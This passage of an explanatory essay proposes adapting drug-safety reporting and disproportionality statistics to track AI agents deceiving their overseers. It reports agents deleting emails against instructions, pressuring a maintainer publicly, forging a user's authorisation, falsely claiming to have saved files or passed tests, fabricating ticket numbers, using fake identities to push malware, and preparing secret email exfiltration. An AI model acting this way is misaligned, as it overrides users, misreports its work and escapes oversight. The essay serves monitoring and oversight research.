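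Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and clinicians in the UK report suspected drug reactions to the medicines regulator. They point out that nobody can guarantee that each Yellow Card report is accurate either, but the collection is still valuable evidence. The comparison is fair on that point but weaker on follow-up, because people who file a Yellow Card have chosen to contact the regulator, which can write back with questions. The researchers instead collected public posts and removed the usernames before looking at them. They suggest contacting the posters as a further safeguard for some uses of the data.

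### How reliable the scores are

To test the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then combined the experts' scores into a consensus, usually the average, and compared the scores of nine language models with it. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the consensus, with a kappa of 0.77, and gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task.

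That result does not show that the model judges these posts better than a person. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's alone, so a good rater will tend to agree more closely with the average than with either person's scores. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts that produced the 0.77, so that figure is probably slightly too high.

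Quadratic weighting creates a further problem at the cut-off. The statistic penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so on a ten-point scale a gap of one point carries only 1/81 of the maximum penalty. Yet the gap between 4 and 5 decides whether a post becomes an incident at all, and most of the incidents sit right on that line:

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
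| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

A cut-off of 6 would have left the researchers with 182 incidents instead of 698, and a cut-off of 7 would have left 30. They don't report how many posts scored 4, so readers can't tell how many incidents slightly more generous scoring would have added.

Small error rates also matter because there are so many posts. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts it scored, it would produce about 367 false incident reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low, particularly as the researchers chose the posts to include examples of each behaviour. It would be better to have people score a random sample of the 698 incidents, and another of the posts that scored 3 or 4.

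### Duplicates in the scheming study

Of the 895 posts that passed the scoring, 112 were about one event. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents, had deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Without a check for duplicates, this event would have made up an eighth of the total.

The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording, which left 809 groups. They then merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, if their wording also overlapped slightly, which left 690. This second step sometimes combined separate incidents. On review, six posts about Claude deleting data described six users who had each lost something different, including a mobile app's code and a Downloads folder. Drug databases also have trouble telling similar cases apart, as with the two girls at one school.

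Corrections of this kind brought the total back up to 698, although one of them looks wrong. The researchers split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents. By the researchers' own descriptions, two were later reports of events already in the group and a third was a round-up of failures at several companies. One of the events, the deletion of a production database, appears to be the one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, before the collection period began. A few extra incidents make little difference to a total of 698, but they show why a case needs the date of the event as well as the date of the report. The paper's software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review", so a person may not have made all of these decisions alone.

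### Why 698 is not a count of deceptions

The study counts "scheming-related" incidents, a category that includes cases of either misalignment or concealment on its own. An agent openly ignoring an instruction qualifies, as does an agent deleting the wrong files if a simple misunderstanding seems the less likely explanation.

In the incident with the most posts, the email deletion, the agent openly disobeyed the user's instructions and later acknowledged it. The incident with the highest score also had little to do with deceiving an overseer. After a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The researchers class this as strategic misalignment. The agent was trying to put public pressure on the maintainer, who could see what it was doing.

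Other incidents are much closer to deception:

- Claude wrote itself a message authorising a website's release, released the site, and told the user that the message had come from them.
- A coding agent told its user that it had saved files to disk, and confirmed this twice when asked to check, but it had saved nothing and the data was lost.
- Over several months, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, invented review queues and ticket numbers for a user who was submitting edits to its online encyclopedia.

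Shaffer Shane and colleagues report "numerous examples" of strategic deception but give no total. They could probably produce one, because their scoring model also rated every post separately for misalignment and for concealment. But that total would include cases where the deceived party was not an overseer. A programmer who runs a coding agent is an overseer, because they deploy the agent and need accurate accounts of its work to control it. The person submitting encyclopedia edits, however, was an ordinary customer, and in another incident Claude Code misled Google's Gemini model to get a video transcribed.

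Many of the published examples also rely on a confession. A user confronts the system, and it "admits" that it made up the results to sound authoritative. This is weak evidence of a motive, because language models often agree with an angry user. The researchers similarly warn that the reasoning models write out before answering does not always reflect how they reached the answer. They conclude that scheming is difficult to establish in any individual incident, and that poor understanding of instructions may better explain the most harmful ones.

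MedDRA's approach to coding would help here. The study's software for finding duplicates has separate labels for "fabricate", "hallucinate", "lie" and "cheat", and a false claim to have run a test might fall under any of them depending on how angry the user was. A more useful term would describe only what someone could observe, such as "agent reported an action that does not appear in the log". Analysts could still group such terms under "possible deception" when searching for a signal, and coders would not have to decide whether a claim was a lie or a hallucination.

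### Counts since March 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued its monitoring through the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. Its definition still includes behaviour "related to scheming", so these are not counts of deceptions either. In one recent incident, a personal agent, without its user's knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get the user a place. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent told anyone anything false.

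The observatory still relies on posts on X, and Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026) notes that the observatory therefore expects its figures to be too low. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, so a deception in a hospital or a government office would be much less likely to appear. A rise in the count could also reflect more agents in use or more people posting, and so could the 4.9-fold monthly increase in the original study.

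Other collections use such different units that their totals can't be compared. The OECD's monitor, which is built from news coverage, covers all 300 or more of the July incidents in one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). In March, its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) also grouped many reports of deleted emails and deceived users as a single incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, gives each incident its own number. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, about half as many as the observatory recorded in July alone.

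Developers can see far more than any of these projects because they hold the records of how people use their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, 4.8% of responses from its earlier model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode were deceptive. At the lower rate, a million responses would include about 21,000 deceptive ones, thirty times the number of incidents in the scheming study. OpenAI's rate has a denominator, which posts on X cannot supply, but OpenAI chose the definition and did the counting, and outsiders cannot repeat the count without the conversations. The two counts also use different units, so Grok's months of invented ticket numbers are one incident in the study but would be many responses under OpenAI's method.

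In 2026 developers disclosed more individual incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report of 26 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure covers many kinds of unexpected behaviour, and nobody has said how many involved a false statement. *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI announced a system for disclosing such events in the same month and described six more. Six published accounts out of tens of thousands would be weak evidence of how common deception is, even if all six involved it, because the company selects which ones to publish.

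### What an AI deception case needs

A case of suspected deception needs somewhat more than a drug case, because the event is harder to observe than a rash. Six fields would cover most of what an analyst has to know:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the product it was running in, and the date and time |
| Tools and instructions | What the system could do, and what the developer, deployer and user had told it to do |
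| False statement | The exact words or the altered record, and what was actually true |
| Who was misled | The person or monitoring program, their role, and whether they relied on the statement |
| Contrary information | What the model had already received or done that contradicted the statement |
| Log | The full record of the episode, or where the developer is keeping it |

Like a drug case, the case also needs a reporter. If the reporter is a monitoring program, its version matters too, because a more sensitive monitor would raise the count even if the model had not changed.

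The engineer whose coding agent claimed to have run safety tests could fill these in easily. The log shows that the test command failed at 14:02 and that the agent wrote "all tests passed" at 14:05. The engineer approved the release five minutes later. The instructions show whether someone had told the agent to lie as a joke. The error message from 14:02 is the contrary information, and it makes it much less likely that the agent simply didn't know the tests had failed. It does not prove intent, because a model can fail to use information it has received, especially in a long session. But it distinguishes this case from one in which the test program wrongly reported a pass and the agent repeated it.

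Model version is the field most like a vehicle identification number, which NHTSA can use to identify a car's model year and the factory that built it. The scheming study's software gave all versions of Claude the same label, so its groupings could not show whether a problem began with an update. Many users don't know which version they are using, but the developer can usually find out from the account and the time of use.

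The field recording who was misled would exclude or reclassify several well-publicised incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malware. This was plainly an attempt to deceive, but its target was an outsider with no responsibility for controlling the model. The false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police may have misled nobody, because it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Both incidents should be recorded, but under a different term from deception of overseers.

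An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to classify. After a reset of its working memory, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but said it was uncertain. The agent had prepared to conceal something, but it made no false statement and misled nobody. It would be best to record this as a near miss, with "none" in the fields for the false statement and the person misled, so that analysts can count such preparations separately from completed deceptions.

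If all six fields were required from the start, very few public reports would qualify, and the count would mostly reflect which users knew how to export a log. It would make more sense to accept a case once it identifies the product, the false statement, the person misled and the reporter, which closely match the four elements for drugs. The developer could then supply the exact version, the instructions and the log, and an analyst could look for the contrary information. Until that search is done, the analyst should mark the field "not yet known" and keep the case in the count, because assuming innocent error would remove it before anyone had checked.

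## Testing whether reports are disproportionate

The number of cases alone doesn't show how often a model deceives its overseers. If a regulator holds 30 cases of suspected deception by one model and 10 by another, the first model may deceive more often, or it may just have three times as many users. Dividing the cases by the amount of use would adjust for this, but drug regulators can rarely do so reliably, because sales figures give only a rough idea of how many people take a drug and nobody knows what fraction of its side effects are reported to the regulator.

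Regulators therefore work out what proportion of the reports about one drug concern a particular event, and check whether that proportion is larger than for other drugs. If it is, reports of the event are disproportionate for that drug. Many of the unknowns cancel out in this comparison. If a drug's users are twice as likely as other patients to report anything that goes wrong, reports of the event and reports of everything else both double, and the proportion stays the same.

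*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers developed the method partly to avoid combining reports from one source with usage figures from another, which can add distortions. A regulator of AI would have the same difficulty. One developer may measure use in conversations and another in the amount of text processed, and the people who send in reports may mostly use a free app that accounts for a small part of either total. A developer studying its own records can and should calculate a true rate, as OpenAI did for o3 and GPT-5. A regulator comparing several developers from outside would often have to rely on shares.

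### The two-by-two table

Suppose a regulator has 20,000 reports about AI models, of which 1,000 concern Model A. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Deception of overseers | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 190 | d = 18,810 | 19,000 |
| Total | 220 | 19,780 | 20,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the share of Model A's reports that concern deception divided by the same share for the other models. Deception makes up 30 of Model A's 1,000 reports (3%) and 190 of the other models' 19,000 (1%), so the PRR is 3.0.

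The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds that a report concerns deception are 30 to 970 for Model A and 190 to 18,810 for the other models. Dividing the first by the second gives an ROR of 3.06. The two measures are close when the event makes up a small part of all reports.

Either ratio could be high by chance, so analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval. For the ROR, they take its natural logarithm, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert the results back. The square root here is about 0.199, so the interval runs from 2.07 to 4.52. Since the lower end is well above 1, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The smallest cell contributes most to the width, so the 30 deception reports affect the precision more than another thousand reports about something else would.

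The information component (IC) starts from an expected count, the number of reports there would be if the model had no special link with the event. Across the whole database, 220 of 20,000 reports concern deception, or 1.1%, so Model A's 1,000 reports should include 11. The IC in its usual form is

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

which for Model A is log₂(30.5/11.5), or 1.41. An IC of zero means that the observed and expected counts are equal, and each additional unit means a doubling.

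The 0.5 added to both counts makes little difference here, but it matters a great deal when the counts are small. Suppose a rarely used model has one deception report and an expected count of 0.1, based on the database. The observed count is ten times the expected one, yet a single joke or misunderstanding could account for it. Adding 0.5 to both counts reduces the IC from 3.32 to 1.32. If the counts were 100 and 10, the same adjustment would only reduce it from 3.32 to 3.26. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate towards "no association" when there is little evidence. It is useful because a large database contains thousands of product-event pairs with only one or two reports, and many of their raw ratios will be very high by chance.

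The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) applies the same idea using the whole database. The analyst first calculates the ratio of observed to expected reports for every pair of product and event, to learn how much the ratios usually vary. The estimate for each pair combines this general pattern with the pair's own ratio. An estimate based on two reports stays close to the general pattern, while one based on two thousand is almost the same as the pair's own ratio. The four cells of the table are not enough to calculate Model A's EBGM, because it also depends on every other pair.

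In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, members of the Italian chapter of the International Society of Pharmacovigilance set out the usual thresholds:

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] | 3.0 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square of at least 4 |
| ROR | (a × d) / (b × c) | 3.06 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 or 5 reports |
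| IC | log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) | 1.41 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| EBGM | Needs the whole database | Not calculable here | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. With the usual correction for small samples, it is about 33 for Model A, far above the threshold of 4. The lower end of the IC's interval is about 0.8, so Model A also passes the IC's threshold.

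Drug-safety specialists call a result like this a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the full sense only when someone judges the link likely enough to justify checking. The PRR also does not measure risk, so a PRR of 3.0 does not mean that Model A deceives three times as often as other models. If Model A's developer fixed some unrelated faults and complaints about other problems fell from 970 to 470, deception would make up 6% of its reports and the PRR would rise to 6.0, although the model had not become more deceptive.

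### Stimulated reporting

Now suppose a newspaper publishes a story about Model A lying to its developer, and 60 more people report the model for deception. Model A now has 90 deception reports out of 1,060, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to 8.5. The cancelling-out no longer works, because the story has encouraged people to report one kind of problem with one model. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or a legal change, without a matching rise in events.

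Fusaroli and colleagues show the effect with reports of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. Up to 1998, there was one such report, compared with an expected 0.03. That was more than 30 times the expected number, but the interval was so wide that it didn't count as disproportionate. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper, later retracted, had claimed a link, there were 42 reports, compared with an expected 0.4. That was enough to pass any statistical test for chance, but it would still have been wrong to conclude that the vaccine causes autism. Reports of autism also became disproportionate for other vaccines, although none of them causes it.

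Lawsuits can have the same effect. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, when about 101 would be expected. But 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain, and most of them arrived in 2018 and 2019. Only six other reports in VigiBase had that combination. Fusaroli and colleagues think the matching reports probably came from one court case. When they removed all reports with the seven complaints, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

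A duplicate check might not have caught the docetaxel reports, because they may have concerned different patients. But the reports were not independent, so all 886 together carried much less information than reports from 886 doctors who had each noticed something on their own. Reports of AI deception could easily cluster in the same way if a campaign group gave its members a form to fill in, or if users copied each other's prompts to see whether they could get the same lie.

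Analysts can look for stimulated reporting by plotting the ratio over time and marking the dates of news stories, warnings and lawsuits. They can also check when the reported events happened. If 50 of the 60 extra reports about Model A describe conversations held after the story appeared, users may have been trying to provoke the behaviour.

Discarding every stimulated report of deception would be a mistake, however, because publicity may lead people to discover that a model has deceived them. After reading a news story about Model A, an engineer might search last month's logs and find that the model had invented test results four times before the story appeared. To find out whether Model A was unusual, a regulator could ask users of other models to search their logs in the same way, then compare the results.

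### Masking

Stimulated reporting about one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect called masking. If a scandal added 1,000 deception reports about a rival model to the original table, the other models would have 1,190 deception reports out of 20,000, or 5.95%. Model A's rate would still be 3%, so its PRR would fall to 0.50. The regulator's software would no longer flag Model A's 30 reports, even though nothing about Model A had changed.

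Fusaroli and colleagues found a real example in reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause and account for 43% of rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. By 2003, the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis, but the statin reports had pushed its expected count to 23. When the researchers removed the reports of statins with rhabdomyolysis, venlafaxine had 14 reports against an expected 6, enough to be disproportionate. In the unadjusted data, the link did not appear until 2010.

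Many unrelated reports about the same product can also hide a problem. If an outage led users to file another 3,000 complaints about Model A, deception would make up 30 of 4,000 reports, and the PRR for deception would fall to 0.75.

The remedy is to repeat the calculation without the reports that dominate the comparison. Leaving out the rival's 1,000 deception reports would return Model A's PRR to 3.0. An analyst should decide in advance when to do this, for example whenever one product supplies more than a quarter of all reports of an event, because removing rivals one at a time could eventually make almost any product look bad.

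Masking would probably be worse for AI than for drugs. VigiBase contains almost 40 million reports covering medicines and vaccines of every kind, whereas a handful of developers supply the most widely used AI models. One scandal could therefore distort the expected count for all of those models.

Removing a rival's reports cannot solve a more basic problem. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) bases the calculation on the assumption that most of the other products have no link with the event. This is reasonable for drugs, because most drugs do not cause rhabdomyolysis. But AI developers train their models in similar ways, and a shared training method might teach all the models to claim success when they have failed. If deception made up 3% of the reports about every model, every PRR would be 1.0 and the regulator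 would see nothing unusual. Disproportionality can only show that one model is worse than the others, so a regulator would also need a comparison over time or an absolute rate from the developers' own records.

### Differences in how people use a product

A high ratio can also reflect who uses a product or what they use it for. The polio vaccine had 36 reports of growth retardation in VigiBase against an expected 11. But most people who receive the vaccine are small children, the same age group in which doctors notice poor growth. Among children aged from 28 days to two years, there were 34 reports against an expected 31, so age largely explained the apparent link.

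For AI, the equivalent of age may be the kind of work a model does. An agent that edits files and runs tests for hours has many more chances to misreport its actions than a chatbot answering one question. Suppose that most reports about Model A come from people using it for coding, while most reports about the other models come from people using them for chat. The invented figures could then break down like this:

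| Kind of use | Model A: deception reports | Other models: deception reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 29 of 800 (3.6%) | 110 of 3,000 (3.7%) |
| Chat | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 80 of 16,000 (0.5%) |
| All uses | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 190 of 19,000 (1.0%) |

Within each kind of use, Model A is no worse than the others. Its PRR of 3.0 comes entirely from its popularity with programmers. The regulator should then focus on coding agents in general rather than Model A, because deception's share of reports is more than seven times as high for coding agents as for chat.

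Comparing like with like can also uncover a problem. Finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates and hair loss, had 59 reports of breast cancer when 47 were expected, a difference that could have been chance. But nearly all its users are men, and the background included many women, who are much more likely to get breast cancer. Among men alone, there were 47 reports when about 1 was expected. Similarly, a model might have an ordinary number of deception reports overall but far more than expected in very long sessions, or when its context indicates that a monitoring program is checking its work.

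A product can also be blamed for the effects of another product used at the same time. Hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, had 512 reports of cough, when 455 were expected. Patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which cause coughing. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed reports that mentioned ACE inhibitors, the excess disappeared. Many AI agents combine a model from one company with software from another, so a model could be blamed for false progress messages that the software generated.

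Sometimes the supposed side effect is the reason for using the product. Lanadelumab had 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, when only 0.6 would be expected by chance. Doctors prescribe the drug only for that disorder, which is inherited and so cannot be caused by a medicine. Similarly, if a database of AI deception reports mixed experiments with ordinary use, a model that researchers often use for deception experiments would have a misleadingly high number of reports.

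Restricting the comparison can hide a real effect. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to damage the heart, and it had 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only serious reports, it had 261 against an expected 291, so the signal disappeared. Patients on pembrolizumab tend to be frail, so even their reports of milder events often counted as serious and were kept. The restriction removed a larger share of the milder reports about other drugs, which made heart failure a larger share of the reports used for comparison. If a law requires AI developers to report only grave incidents, the database is restricted in this way from the start, and later analysis cannot recover the missing reports.

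### Performance on known drug reactions

Researchers test these methods by applying them to old reports and comparing the results with reactions that doctors have since established. The European Medicines Agency recommends measuring sensitivity (the proportion of real reactions that the method flags), positive predictive value (the proportion of flags that turn out to be real reactions), and how long the method takes to flag a reaction.

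Evans and colleagues, who introduced the PRR in 2001, tested it on 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK's Yellow Card data. They required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4, and 481 drug-event pairs met these criteria. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already recognised, 13% probably resulted from the patient's illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. The share of false alarms was therefore between 13% and 30%, depending on how many in the last group were real reactions. This is encouraging, but the study did not measure sensitivity, because the researchers did not count the reactions that the PRR had missed.

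Candore and colleagues (2015) drew up a list of known reactions for 220 products and used it to test 15 sets of rules, month by month, on seven databases belonging to drug companies and to national and international organisations. No method was best on every database. Changing the threshold made a large difference, but switching between measures such as the PRR and the IC made very little. A lower threshold catches more real reactions but also produces more false alarms, whichever measure is used.

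The European Medicines Agency draws several practical conclusions from research of this kind:

- Using the lower end of the confidence interval as the threshold works better without a second threshold for the ratio itself.
- Setting that lower end above 1 may miss reactions that raise the risk only slightly.
- To reduce false alarms, it is better to require more reports than to require a higher ratio.
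- Positive predictive value falls as a drug spends longer on the market, so regulators may want to vary their effort over a product's life.
- Analysing subgroups separately works better than combining them into one adjusted figure, at least in large databases.

The agency also warns that sensitivity and positive predictive value depend on which known reactions the researchers chose and when they ran the test. The figures are best for comparing methods on the same database, and the 70% from the Yellow Card study may not apply to reports about AI. An AI regulator would have to run its own test, which would require a list of models known to deceive in particular ways. No such list exists, although developers could start one with faults they had confirmed and corrected.

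The number of comparisons also affects false alarms. Suppose a regulator tracks 50 models and 40 kinds of problem, which makes 2,000 pairs. If no model had a special link with any problem, a rule based on the lower end of a 95% interval could still flag as many as 50 pairs, because chance alone puts the lower end too high about 2.5% of the time. Shrinkage reduces this number but doesn't guarantee any particular limit. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a systematic review of 92 drug-safety studies, which found that most had not dealt adequately with multiple comparisons.

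The methods work best for rare events that drugs usually cause, and much less well for common events with many causes, such as heart attacks. Researchers later showed that insurance and medical records could have revealed the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib about four years earlier than voluntary reports did. Deception of overseers may be more like heart attacks, because it can look like an ordinary mistake, and language models make many mistakes. If so, a developer's routine logs would be a better place to look for it than a database of complaints.

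A ratio below the threshold does not prove that a drug is safe either. VigiBase had 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight for the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet the centre that runs VigiBase had identified this as a signal in 2009 from 16 well-documented cases. In four of them, the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient started again. Disproportionality analysis gives every report the same weight, so an analyst who looked only at the counts would have missed the details that made these cases convincing.

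### The scheming study as a test over time

The study of scheming on X by Shaffer Shane and colleagues allows a rough comparison over time. They found 65 scheming-related incidents in the first month (12 October to 12 November 2025) and 319 in the last (9 February to 12 March 2026), 4.9 times as many. Some of that increase might reflect more people posting about AI misbehaviour, but posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined a mention of AI with any negative reaction increased only 1.3-fold.

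Replacing the two rows in Model A's table with the two months gives a "PRR" for the last month of (319/53,449) / (65/31,159), or about 2.9, with an interval from roughly 2.2 to 3.7. The researchers made a similar comparison using the average daily proportions, which rose from 0.21% to 0.61%. The figures are not quite comparable to those for a drug, because the researchers had removed duplicates from the incidents but not from the screened posts. Even so, a rise of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

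Unlike a comparison between models, this one can detect a rise in deception across all of them, which would increase the share of incidents over time but leave their PRRs unchanged. However, the result also reflects everything else that changed over those months. OpenClaw and several new models designed for agents came out between November and March. If people moved from chatbots to agents, incidents would have increased even if no individual model had become more likely to scheme.

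Changes in reporting could have had the same effect. A post had to show clear evidence to count as an incident, so if more people had started posting full screenshots, the count would have risen even if the models behaved the same way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible explanation, along with wider use and more capable models. They have no figure for the total number of interactions and conclude that their method cannot reliably track whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

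The increase is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of what caused it. Developers could help narrow down the causes by reporting how many agent tasks their models performed in each of the two months. If agents performed five times as many tasks in the second month, the rate of incidents per task would have stayed about the same. If they performed twice as many, most of the increase would still need explaining.

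### Checking reports as they arrive

Regulators test reports repeatedly as they accumulate. The European Medicines Agency mentions monthly checks, and more frequent ones during vaccination campaigns. Each check can produce a false alarm. If an analyst uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applies it to all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, the overall chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

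*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a family of tests that an analyst can run after every new report. The tests are meant to find groups of people whom a single system harms more than others, such as patients of a certain age or loan applicants of a certain race. A test flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where β is a tolerance that the analyst chooses.

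Dai and colleagues suggest that the groups could be batches of a medicine instead of kinds of people, which would reveal a manufacturing fault. For AI, they could be versions of a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's newest version handles 10% of tasks and the developer sets β at 2. The test then checks whether that version accounts for more than 20% of the deception reports.

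One form of the test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with £1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will concern the newest version. With the largest stake the method allows, the analyst's money is multiplied by 1.8 if the report concerns that version and by 0.8 if it does not. These odds are fair if the version's true share of reports is exactly 20%, because the average result is then 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Ville's inequality implies that, at that share, the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting goes on. If the money reaches £100, the developer can conclude that the version's share is probably above 20%.

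Testing all five versions at this level keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The test takes less time when the problem is worse. If half of the reports concerned the newest version, the money would grow by a factor of about 1.2 per report and pass £100 after about 26 reports. If 30% concerned it, reaching £100 would take about 230 reports with the same stake. Dai and colleagues adjust the stake as reports come in, which shortens the test in cases like the second.

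The researchers tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2, and fed in the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. Depending on the version, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to test. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, because the official figures gave age and sex separately.

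In a second, harder trial, they took 183,000 rejected mortgage applications from three large US lenders and simulated which applicants would complain. They wanted to find groups in which people with healthy finances were unusually likely to be refused. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag its first group, depending on who tended to complain. In those groups, such refusals were about 1.7 times as common as in the whole population. With β at 1.8, the test needed an average of about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low tolerance and raising it later, which is mathematically valid.

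The test controls errors about shares of reports, but conclusions about harm require further assumptions. The analyst must know each group's share of users and be able to put an upper limit on how much more readily one group reports than another. Dai and colleagues give an example in which no group reports its harms more than 25% more readily than average. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, it suffers harm at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times as often as average. A developer comparing versions would know how many tasks each had handled, so the first assumption would be easy to meet. The second could fail if cautious customers stayed on the old version while enthusiasts, who report much more readily, moved to the new one.

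In their basic form, the tests also treat reports as independent. With the stakes in the example, eight reports in a row about the newest version would turn £1 into £110 and set off the alarm. The alarm would be justified if eight users had each found a false log entry on their own, but eight people who had read the same post and tried the same prompt could also set it off in an afternoon. The developer would therefore have to check how the reporters came across the problem before relying on the result.

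## Deciding when a few reports are enough

Tests that compare shares of reports need a fair number of cases, but drug regulators sometimes act with fewer. In July 1999, US health officials asked doctors to stop giving infants a new vaccine after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction. In April 2021, they paused a Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot. Whether so few reports are enough depends on how many would have come in if the product were harmless, and on how well each report rules out other explanations.

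### How surprising three reports are

Suppose a regulator receives three reports of the same illness in people taking a new medicine. To judge whether three is a lot, an analyst estimates how often the illness occurs without the medicine. If it normally affects one person in a million each month, and 100,000 people take the medicine for a month, the analyst would expect 0.1 cases. At a rate of 50 per million, the expected number rises to 5.

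When cases occur independently, their number follows a pattern called the Poisson distribution. With an expected count of λ, the chance of three or more cases is

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The part after the minus sign is the combined chance of zero, one or two cases. With an expected count of 0.1, the formula gives 0.000155, or about 1 in 6,500. With an expected count of 5, it gives 87.5%, and three reports would be fewer than usual.

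The formula gives the chance that a harmless medicine would produce so many reports, which is different from the chance that the medicine is harmless. As with disproportionality tests, a regulator that checks many products will see some clusters by luck. When the expected count is small, a small error in it can also change the result a lot. If the true expected count were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of three or more reports would rise to about 1 in 70, and an analyst could easily be wrong by that much about a rare illness. Under-reporting, by contrast, makes the evidence look weaker than it is. If doctors report only a tenth of cases, three reports may represent thirty patients.

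### Europe's list of designated medical events

For some illnesses, a regulator can skip the calculation. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Its 62 terms include aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels.

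According to the European Medicines Agency, medicines cause most cases of some of these events. When one is reported, a medicine is therefore highly likely to be responsible, even if the statistics show no excess. The agency recommends that assessors give such reports priority for clinical review, whatever the statistical methods show. It sets no minimum number, so a single report can be enough to start a review. If the patient was taking several medicines, the reviewer still has to work out which one was responsible.

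The list also includes some serious events that the agency does not want assessors to miss. But the agency notes that an event's seriousness has no obvious relation to the probability that a medicine caused it, and that prioritizing every report of a death could produce many false alarms. Old and sick people often die while taking medicines that did them no harm. For a similar reason, the list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population.

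### RotaShield: 15 reports and an expected count of 15

The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. By 7 July 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel, and all 15 recovered.

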